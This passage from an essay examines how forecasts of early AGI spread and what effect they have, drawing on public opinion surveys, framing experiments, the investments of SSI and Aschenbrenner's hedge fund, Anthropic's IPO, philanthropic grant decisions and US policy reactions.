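Forecasts with early dates have several advantages. They are surprising, and their dates fall within the period for which readers are planning a career, a mortgage or children. They also allow a more detailed story, because a scenario set two years ahead can use today's companies and governments, while somebody writing about 2065 has to invent most of the world. People who expect AGI soon also have more reason to leave their jobs and promote their forecasts through websites and podcasts than a researcher who expects it in forty years and can work on other things.

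An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Four groups of equal size sincerely forecast AGI in 2028, 2033, 2045 and 2070, but each group's forecasts get half as many shares as the previous group's.

| Forecast | Share of forecasters | Relative number of shares | Share of the forecasts a reader meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 8 | 53% |
| 2033 | 25% | 4 | 27% |
| 2045 | 25% | 2 | 13% |
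| 2070 | 25% | 1 | 7% |

Half the forecasters expect AGI by 2033 and half in 2045 or later, so their median lies between those years, but the median forecast that a reader sees is 2028. The mean is 2044 among the forecasters and 2034 among the forecasts in circulation. A reader who averages every forecast they see will therefore be wrong about what forecasters think, even though nobody has lied or miscalculated. To correct the error, the reader would need to know how much more often people share the early dates, which nobody seems to have measured for real AI forecasts.

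This kind of selection doesn't affect whether the early group is right. If AGI comes in 2028, the most popular forecast will also have been the best. But a reader can infer very little from a forecast's popularity. Selection also can't explain the whole rise of short timelines, because researchers' forecasts also moved earlier in the Grace surveys, which polled them directly.

### A fair warning or crying wolf?

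A few months after *AI 2027* appeared, people on LessWrong argued about whether short forecasts deserved so much attention. One participant said that "Situational Awareness" and *AI 2027* had reached far more ordinary people than other predictions had, so an outsider would reasonably think that AI safety researchers as a group expected AGI between 2027 and 2029. The participant added that if 2028 looked much like 2025, anyone who had become worried by trusting the popular forecasts should calm down and reconsider.

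A defender of the coverage replied that early arrival is the scenario that requires people to act now. If AGI is twenty years away, a reasonably sensible government will have time to respond later. Someone might therefore spend most of this year's effort on an outcome with a 20% chance, as a family insures a house that will probably never burn down. Another participant suggested that even a 10% chance by 2027 was perhaps a hundred times what most people assumed, and that this was reason enough to make them think it through.

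The critics answered that people share short forecasts because they are startling, not for that reason, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if this produced exactly the amount of attention good planning calls for. One of them proposed first discounting the forecasts' popularity and then deciding how much extra weight early dates deserve. The defender largely agreed. He thought the current coverage would leave many people believing that experts had confidently predicted a short timeline, and he expected trouble when the dates passed. He said he would like to help produce something like *AI 2027* for longer timelines.

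Some participants suspected that the authors had picked an early date to frighten people. Kokotajlo denied it: "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." By then his median was the end of 2028. His recorded forecasts support him, since his median had been 2027 from the end of 2022, well before he had a scenario to promote, until early 2025.

People can lose trust in forecasters even when their warnings are sincere. The participant who had mentioned a 10% chance by 2027 gave a median of 2030 to 2032, and expected still to feel in 2028 that only a few years were left. Another commenter replied that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either nothing or a certainty, and predicted that the public would forget *AI 2027* by 2028 or use its failure to dismiss better-supported warnings. Both can be right, because they have different audiences in mind. When an honest forecaster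 gives early dates a 20% chance, about four in five of those dates should pass without the event. Readers who remember the 20% will expect those misses, but people who saw only the year in the title will count them as false alarms.

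## What the public expects and whether forecasts change its views

Most people have never read *AI 2027* or "Situational Awareness". Many still give pollsters dates for superhuman AI as early as those in the viral forecasts, while others say it will never arrive. Which answer is more common depends to a surprising degree on the wording of the question.

### From five years to never

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults after giving them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute calls the first group a majority, though 49% is just under half.

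Americans had given similar dates two years earlier. In the Sentience Institute's nationally representative Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the median answers in 2023 were two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence. Metaculus users at the time put AGI about nine years away. AIMS respondents received no definitions. Most researchers treat AGI and human-level AI as much the same thing, so the three-year gap between them suggests that many respondents were guessing what the terms meant. The two years for AGI ended in 2025, but nobody can judge whether that answer was right without knowing what respondents meant by AGI.

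The medians may also exclude some respondents. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the academic paper on AIMS, explains that respondents could enter a number of years, say that sentient AI already exists, or say that it never will. The paper's median for sentience covers only those who expected it in the future, and the questions about AGI and superintelligence had the same format. Suppose that, of 100 people, 10 say AGI already exists, 30 say it never will, and the other 60 give numbers with a median of two years. Only 40 of the 100 then think that AGI already exists or will within two years, although a headline would say that the typical adult expects it within two years.

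Swedes were far more sceptical. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to complete a survey online or on paper between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. Respondents first said whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and only those who said yes to a development then chose a date for it.

| Development | Within 5 years | 6–10 years | 11–20 years | More than 20 years | Will not happen |
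|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 22% | 35% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 9% | 19% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as people | 5% | 8% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 3% | 6% | 14% | 11% | 66% |

Forty-nine percent of Americans expected superhuman AI within five years, while 3% of Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence in the same time. Swedes could easily answer "will not happen", which explains some of the difference, but not most of it. Only about 9% of the Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence at all thought it would come within five years, so if the doubters had been forced to pick a date and had spread their answers the same way, the overall Swedish figure would still have been only about 9%.

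The Swedish question also added a condition about human control, and a person can expect superhuman AI but trust people to control it. The Americans had just read a description of superhuman AI, which may have made it seem more real, and they answered a year later, after more new models had come out. Sampling could also matter, because three quarters of the Swedes invited did not reply, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than those who didn't. Nobody has asked the same people both sets of questions, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed.

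### More believers in superintelligence than in capable robots

In the Swedish survey, more people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected computers or robots able to do every type of job as well as people (28.4%). This looks like a mistake, because superintelligence sounds harder to build. At least about 5% of respondents expected superintelligence but not machines that could do every type of job.

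Their answers could be consistent. A superintelligence could outthink everyone and still be unable to do physical work, and "all types of jobs" includes nursing and plumbing. Similarly, the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected the full automation of labour decades later than machines that beat people at every task. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that asking about jobs made their respondents more sceptical in the same way.

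People can also approach the two questions differently. Someone who hears "all types of jobs" can run through the jobs they know and stop at the first one a robot could not do, roughly as a forecaster would. A machine escaping human control is a familiar story from films, and people can judge how likely it is by how easily they can picture it. This habit can lead to the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more probable than one of its own parts.

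Other answers in the survey fit this explanation. The researchers statistically sorted respondents into groups with similar answers. In the group they called ambivalent, 42% of the sample, 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, 70% expected mass unemployment and 69% expected serious damage to democracy. Among the optimists, 47% of the sample, the figures were 11%, 21% and 14%. Some of this clustering comes from the method itself, which forms the groups from these answers. But the ambivalent group was also less confident about medical breakthroughs than the optimists, at 81% against 96%. If people had treated superintelligence mainly as a question of how capable AI will become, those who expected it should have been the most confident about such breakthroughs.

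People who expected both superintelligence and robots able to do every job tended to give similar dates for both (a correlation of 0.70). Respondents who rated their own knowledge of AI highly expected superintelligence slightly later than others did, but the correlation was weak (0.14).

### Where the public is slower than the experts

When a question describes something specific, the public does not appear to expect it sooner than specialists do, in contrast to the AIMS medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments). One question asked by what year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030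 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters, and 2037 among the public.

All three groups also predicted how long a task AI would be able to do, at the same success rate, by the end of 2026. The public's median was three hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. At least half of the public respondents had therefore underestimated what AI would do within weeks, though they might also have told a pollster that superintelligence was five years away.

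The institute's date for AGI is much later than most of those in the news. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters 2047. These dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying the experts' probabilities for each date by that 80% gives an approximate overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by the late 2050s. The panel was also predicting when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives.

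### What Anthropic's staff expect

Employees of AI companies expect much more from AI than the public does, and much sooner. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, who answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

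| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of the work they do now | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
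| Economic growth in 2030 that their answers imply (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was much the same. The researchers conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in how they think the labour market works.

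That is a sensible reading of the figures about people's own jobs. Much of the work at an AI company is programming and research, which AI does unusually well, so an engineer who says 75% and a care worker who says 10% may both be right. It explains the answers about a Nobel-level discovery less well, because that question was about the same AI for everyone. Anthropic's staff can see models before the public does and may know more. But they also chose to work there, partly because many already thought AI would be enormously important, and they stand to gain if it is. Müller and Bostrom's survey had the same difficulty with attendees of AGI conferences, and surveying more employees would not resolve it.

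The researchers calculated the growth figures of 5.4% and 17.1% by putting each person's answers into an economic model built at Anthropic. Nobody in the survey predicted either figure. The public's figure is still remarkable, because the American economy has usually grown 2 or 3% a year in recent decades. Many people unknowingly described a boom while giving cautious answers about their own work. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between the two groups.

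The dates predicted by Anthropic staff and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are further apart than those of any two groups of the public, but they are for different milestones. A single AI system could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still be worse at accounting than a good accountant.

### Polls cannot show who persuaded whom

These polls can't show whether *AI 2027*, which millions of people have encountered in some form, made anyone expect AI sooner. Suppose 60% of people who had heard of the scenario expected superintelligence within five years, against 35% of everyone else. The scenario might have convinced some of them, but people who already thought superintelligence was near are also more likely to click on a link about it. Someone who works with AI agents all day may hear of *AI 2027* and expect rapid progress without either causing the other. Comparing polls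 from different years does not help much, because new products and news about layoffs reach the public along with the forecasts.

In summer 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Using the same people rules out a change in the sample as an explanation for any shift. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Forecasts of short AI timelines circulated widely in those months but evidently did not transform the views of the public respondents, though they could have had an effect that something else cancelled out.

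Researchers can solve this problem with an experiment that randomly assigns who reads a forecast. Apart from chance, the groups then differ only in what they have read.

### Telling people that AI will take their jobs in 2026

Two political scientists, Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University and Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the procedure. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The predicted date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group received no information about dates. All participants then estimated when their own and other people's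 jobs would be automated, said how sure and how worried they were, and gave their views on several policies.

Menon and Zhang were testing construal level theory, a psychological theory that people tend to think of distant events in the abstract and near ones in concrete detail. If so, a threat two years away should feel more pressing than one 36 years away and make people more eager for the government to act.

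It did neither. Their abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), states that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. Nor did they raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast and compared them with the control group, concern about technological unemployment was higher, but views on policy were still the same. Reading that AI would take people's jobs had a modest effect, and the date in the text added little or nothing. (In its press release UC Merced says at one point that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. The abstract does not support that.)

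Only the group that read "2060" was significantly more worried about losing jobs than the control group. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that this worry was about the next ten years. That makes the result stranger, because someone who took the 2060 forecast literally would have less reason to worry about that period than someone who believed the 2026 one. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 was easier to believe. In March 2024, participants could see people in offices and hospitals doing the same work as always and dismiss a prediction that AI would replace them within two years. Someone who accepts the 2060 forecast may begin to wonder about the years before it.

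This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, since the researchers did not vary how credible the forecasts seemed. The result could also be due to chance. With three dates and a long list of questions, one unexpected result is not very surprising, and finding a significant effect for 2060 but not for 2026 does not prove that the two effects differ.

The groups were also fairly small. If they were equal in size, each had about 610 people, so a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups on a yes-or-no question would be hard to distinguish from chance. The study therefore makes a large effect of the date unlikely but does not rule out a small one. By March 2024, most participants had probably also heard for more than a year that AI might take their jobs, so the control group was not new to the idea. Participants read one short text once and answered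 immediately, so the experiment does not show what happens to someone who spends months on r/singularity or watches four-hour interviews with forecasters.

The people who dismissed the 2026 forecast were right about the date. The year is nearly over, and AI has not replaced nurses and teachers.

An earlier framing experiment had a similar result. Zhang co-wrote a 2019 report on American attitudes for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The survey included a question about whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they destroyed. The 2,000 respondents were randomly assigned to hear it with no time frame or with one of 10, 20 or 50 years. The answers did not differ significantly between the groups, and about a quarter of people in each said they did not know. Someone with a definite timeline in mind should answer differently about the next 10 years and the next 50. Most respondents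 seem to have had a general feeling about machines and jobs that was not tied to a date, which would help explain why changing the date in a forecast had so little effect on Menon and Zhang's participants.

### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

Critics of the singularity narrative often complain that it distracts people from the harms AI is already causing, such as spreading false information and repeating the prejudices in its training data. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant,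 Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

As one would expect, people who read the headlines about extinction rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe higher than the control group did. The difference was about a quarter of a point in both experiments that used a five-point scale. The distraction hypothesis predicts that their concern about immediate harms would fall at the same time, but there is only weak evidence that it did.

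| What people judged about immediate harms | Early experiment | Final experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant | Up 0.07, not significant |
| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, borderline | Up 0.11, not significant |

The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction, but it just missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests one would expect three or four to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck alone. They then ran the final experiment with 4,800 people, and the effect did not reappear. In every condition, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

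The result is fairly convincing about what it measured, but it concerns the danger in the story more than the date. The participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, so they were not a random sample of either country. A person who rates each risk separately can also worry more about all of them at once, whereas a newspaper editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Similarly, the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding weighs against the idea that the narrative simply distracts individuals, but leaves open how it affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

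### Worry and priority

Pollsters find much worry about AI. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 48% of respondents were concerned that AI was likely to cause human extinction. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans at the end of 2025, 64% feared job loss, the most common fear in every state. These figures do not show how much people care about AI compared with other issues.

Some people also agree with survey statements just to be polite. The Sentience Institute found that 71% of Americans supported regulation that slows AI development. When it asked instead whether they opposed such regulation, 37% said they did. The two figures add up to 108%, so some people must have been agreeing with whichever statement they were shown.

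Respondents in the 2019 report for GovAI rated AI near the bottom of 15 global risks. On average, they put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest, compared with 68% for cyber attacks and 69% for natural disasters. They rated the size of AI's impact second from last, just above that of a failure to address climate change. These answers date from before ChatGPT, and the order may well have changed since.

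The polling company Gallup uses a stricter test. It regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list to choose from. If 100 people all rated their worry about AI at 8 out of 10 and their worry about prices at 9, none would name AI, even though all of them were very worried about it. If inflation then fell and their worry about prices dropped to 7, all 100 might name AI, although nobody had become more worried about it.

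The Gallup measure is hard to forecast because it depends on every other problem as well as on AI. *AI 2027* included it in its scenario, and the team counts it as their biggest predictive error.

Political conflict can push an issue up the public's list of priorities, but AI has caused less of it than one might expect. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ask why, using a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They note that people widely expect AI to transform work and that earlier technological upheavals have often divided voters, yet by early 2026 AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

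Gallup's question can also miss concern about AI when people name its effects instead. A translator who has lost most of her clients to AI may answer "unemployment" or "the cost of living", and Gallup will then count her as worried about the economy.

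## Investors, donors and governments since 2022

Forecasts of early AGI seem to have changed few minds among the general public, but they could still have large effects by persuading a few hundred people who manage big funds, run foundations or write laws. Predictions have influenced funding for other technologies too, and sociologists were studying how this happens two decades before ChatGPT.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

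The field is known as the sociology of expectations, and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is an editorial about it. Harro van Lente, one of its four authors, had earlier traced how promises about a technology turn into requirements. An engineer or a company announces that something valuable will soon be possible. Funders supply money, and the recipients take on targets, contracts and deadlines. Rivals may doubt the promise, but they see others preparing and decide that staying out is riskier than joining. Their entry makes the promise look more credible and brings in more money.

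A performative expectation is a prediction that changes what people fund or build, and so helps or hinders its own fulfilment. Moore's law is the usual example. For decades chip companies planned their research to keep up with the expected doubling, because each assumed its competitors would. The industry therefore helped create the regularity that Kurzweil relied on.

Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a technology has a market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful and somebody has to keep paying for it. A company with no product should therefore depend on its promise much more than one with millions of customers. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, adds that early hype is often vastly disproportionate to the results, though its examples are fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology.

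Investors care how soon a promised payoff will arrive because they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait. Suppose an investor wants 25% a year and sees a 10% chance that a company will one day be worth $1 trillion. That chance is worth about $41 billion now if the day is four years away, about $11 billion if it is ten years away, and just over $1 billion if it is twenty years away. Moving the date from four years to twenty lowers the value as much as cutting the probability from 10% to less than 0.3%.

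Almost any investment in a new technology seems to fit the theory afterwards, so a fair test has to consider what the investor, donor or politician said at the time and whether they had other reasons to make the same choice.

### A company without a product

In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Hetzner (2024) quotes the announcement: "SSI is our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap." That September the company raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. In 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, still without a product or a stated business model. The venture firm Greenoaks led the round with $500 million, and according to The Decoder even investors learned little about the research they were funding. Fortune (2025) compared SSI with Anthropic, then worth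 about $60 billion, and the search company Perplexity, worth about $9 billion, both of which had products on sale.

SSI's backers were investing in Sutskever as well as in the promise of superintelligence. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* attributes their interest to his track record and the company's approach, while OODA Loop attributes it to a general appetite for start-ups led by prominent researchers. The Decoder saw a similar trend at Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. She talked about AI that people could understand and customise, so a famous founder could evidently raise a great deal without promising superintelligence.

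SSI also set no date for its promise. Its founding statement said that superintelligence was within reach, and Sutskever later told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected a machine that could learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, in five to twenty years. In the example above, the chance is worth $33 billion if that takes five years and $1 billion if it takes twenty. Nobody outside the deal knows how long the investors expected it to take, or whether they reasoned this way. They could also make money without superintelligence if a larger company bought SSI for its team. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, and when that failed it hired Gross.

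### Aschenbrenner's fund

The forecast's effect is easier to see in the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made both the forecast and the investments. After publishing "Situational Awareness", he started a hedge fund of the same name, which managed $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025). Gross was among the first backers, along with the investor Nat Friedman and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund bought shares in companies that make memory chips and run data centres, and grew to $45 billion. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own.

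Borrowing on that scale nearly destroyed the fund. A fund that borrows three dollars for each of its own holds four dollars of shares, so it loses 68 cents of its own dollar if they fall 17%. In July 2026 traders worried about how much companies were spending on AI without clear returns, and some memory stocks fell by 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, Aschenbrenner sold shares to provide it, and his sales pushed prices down further. Rivals who had worked out what he owned bet against him. He ended up selling most of his public holdings to the investment firm Citadel for more than 10% below the market price, and the fund lost 67% in a month.

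*Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. An investment of $100 in January would therefore have grown to about $539 by the end of June and fallen to $188.50 three months later, while $100 invested at the end of June would have fallen to $35.

On 24 November Aschenbrenner sent his investors a 167-page letter forecasting superintelligence in 2028. According to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* ("The 'AI stock god' whose positions blew up wrote a 167-page letter"), he also forecast about three years' worth of progress, at the 2024 pace, in 2027 alone. He expected the leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and more than 400 of the S&P 500 companies to end up with little value.

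Aschenbrenner mainly argues that AI has begun to speed up AI research. At Anthropic, AI agents work 19 hours for every hour a researcher works, and each engineer delivers more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. METR, the AI testing organisation, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that by October the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help. METR's estimate is the best evidence in the letter because it measures results. It also suggests that a huge increase in code has so far brought a much smaller increase in progress. Aschenbrenner puts the overall speed-up at 1.5 to 2 times, and it would have to grow a good deal for his date of 2028 to hold.

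The fund's results are very weak evidence of whether he is right. An investor who expected only a boom in data centres could have bought the same memory companies in 2025 and made the same profit. The July loss came from borrowing and would have happened whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2028. It is also unclear how many of his clients believed that date. The first backers joined when he had little to show except the essay, but by 2026 new clients could have joined just for the returns.

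His biggest private holding is Anthropic, and in July he was about to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. They met at the FTX Future Fund, a foundation that funded AI safety. He shared an office with Patel, whose podcast had introduced many people to his forecast. When forecasters, investors and builders know one another this well, their agreement about AI timelines is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people.

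### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) quotes a Reuters report on an earlier draft, in which the company bet that AI would transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the final version, identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, which makes Good's intelligence explosion a commercial strategy. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not close the loop, as one would expect from van Lente's account.

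*Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) put the company's commitments for computing and infrastructure at $518 billion. For the October filing, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives a figure of $750 billion, while Mowshowitz gives roughly $800 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, and missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements. Such terms make it hard for a company to decide that progress should slow down.

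Gruber, a technology blogger, argues that Anthropic's share price makes sense only to people who expect the company to win a race to a "godlike super intelligence". The sales figures make that doubtful, because another year of very rapid growth could justify the price without a singularity. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The company was reportedly aiming for a valuation of more than $2 trillion, about 30 times its revenue at that quarter's rate. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing. If it kept growing that fast for another year, $2 trillion would be about seven times revenue, a fairly ordinary price for a successful software company.

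That growth is far from certain. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of the revenue in 2025, and many of the largest customers have no long-term contract. The $42 billion loss reported for 2025 is less alarming than it looks, since the operating loss was $8.06 billion. Cash flow was positive by the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Shares in other companies linked to AI had been falling for weeks. The Nasdaq index lost 5.5% on 5 November. Reuters reported that investors were worried that day about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats'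 victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.

None of those worries concerns the date of AGI. The sell-off came while Anthropic's models were, by METR's estimate, improving nearly twice as fast as before. If share prices mainly reflected belief in short timelines, they should have risen. Investors can expect very rapid progress and still doubt that the owners of chip factories and data centres will be the ones to profit from it.

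### What donors changed

Donors do not need a return, so a distant date for AGI deters them less than it deters investors, but they still became very interested in when it would arrive. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind about when AGI would come and how dangerous it would be. Aschenbrenner and Balwit helped write the announcement. The fund collapsed that November with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it, before it could judge the entries. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 that also covered the probability of AGI by 2043. Both funders presumably expected to act on the answers.

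Open Philanthropy's grants did change. In late 2023 it asked for proposals to test how well AI agents perform realistic tasks, which would help anyone watching for a sudden acceleration. In February 2025 it offered $40 million for technical safety research in a single call, and in its review of 2024 it wrote that it had been too slow to expand such support. These changes are consistent with expecting AGI sooner, but researchers could also now experiment on capable models instead of theorising about them, and many more people wanted to do the work. Even a donor whose median estimate for AGI was still 2050 would therefore have found more worth funding in 2025 than in 2020.

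The influence of one forecast is more direct in funding for scenario writing, though the sums are small. *AI 2027* offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, to get critics to describe the future they expected in equal detail. Think tanks have also written scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels wrote *The future of AI* for policymakers, with five scenarios that have two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI research speeds itself up and in whether one developer or many control the most advanced systems.

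In the slowest of the five scenarios, developers run short of good training data, a final enormous training run disappoints, and an offhand remark about an "AI winter" makes share prices fall sharply. Funding rounds collapse, but people keep using the AI they already have. Policymakers who have read only *AI 2027* will not have thought about such a future. The two endings do not prove that CFG was following *AI 2027*, because governments and oil companies were planning with scenarios long before 2025.

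### Give now or save?

Donors with short timelines usually want to spend faster, and a simple calculation shows when that makes sense. The calculation assumes that money for AI safety is useless once transformative AI has arrived, because the dangers are past or it is too late, and that a dollar does equal good in any year before then. A donor who invests a dollar at 7% has $1.07 after a year, unless AI arrives first. Waiting breaks even when 1.07 × (1 − h) = 1, where h is the chance of arrival during the year, so h is about 6.5%. If that chance stays the same every year, the median arrival is about ten years away, which is also how long money takes to double at 7%.

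| Yearly return on savings | Break-even chance of arrival per year | Break-even median |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.8% | 18 years |
| 7% | 6.5% | 10 years |
| 15% | 13% | 5 years |
| 40% | 29% | 2 years |

On these assumptions, a donor should give now if they expect AI to arrive before their savings would double. The last row shows why some donors prefer to hold AI shares. If AI advances quickly, the shares may rise sharply just when the money is most needed. But a donor who invested in Aschenbrenner's fund at the end of June, planning to give the proceeds away in October, would have had about a third of their original investment left to give.

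The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that a dollar does the same amount of good in any year. New researchers need years of training and new organisations need time to become competent, so early money can do more. Money may also be much more plentiful later. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the share sale has made that wealth easier to spend. If billions of dollars reach AI safety in 2027 or 2028, a grant in 2026 could help prepare people to use that money well.

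Donors who prefer to save reply that they will know more later about which research works, and that hurried grants can waste money and talent. They also expect AI to do much of the safety research, so a dollar could buy far more work in 2028 than it does today. This is a serious argument, but people will still have to decide what the AI should work on and check its results, and an organisation that starts hiring only in 2028 will struggle to do either. Timelines are also spread over many years, and a donor whose median is 2040 may still see a 20% chance of arrival by 2030. Most donors therefore have good reason to give part of their money soon and keep the rest.

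### Vance, Krishnan and the proposed ban

In May 2025 Vice-President Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He took the scenario seriously enough to discuss it, but his answer suggested he felt the United States could not stay out of a race with China.

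There is little sign that reading *AI 2027* changed Vance's policy. In Paris in February 2025, two months before it appeared, he had said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July the administration published a plan for winning the race, with faster permits for data centres and fewer regulations. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wanted readers to conclude that racing is dangerous. The government's actions are much closer to Aschenbrenner's essay, which called for beating China, although a government that cares about economic growth and Chinese competition would not need either document to reach that position.

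Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, objected when Kokotajlo's median forecast moved to 2030 in November 2025. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* says Krishnan was angry at being "sold a bill of goods". Kokotajlo and his co-authors had never promised 2027, but an official who heard about the scenario from a podcast could easily have thought they had. Krishnan's complaint is good evidence that a missed date can make people in government trust forecasters less.

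Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, goes further and says that America built its entire national policy around an early date for AGI. This is an exaggeration, because David Sacks, then the White House's leading adviser on AI, declared in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI were wrong, and the government kept supporting data centres anyway. Marcus also counted Kokotajlo as a convert to the view that AGI would probably not come this decade, but by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved back to mid-2029.

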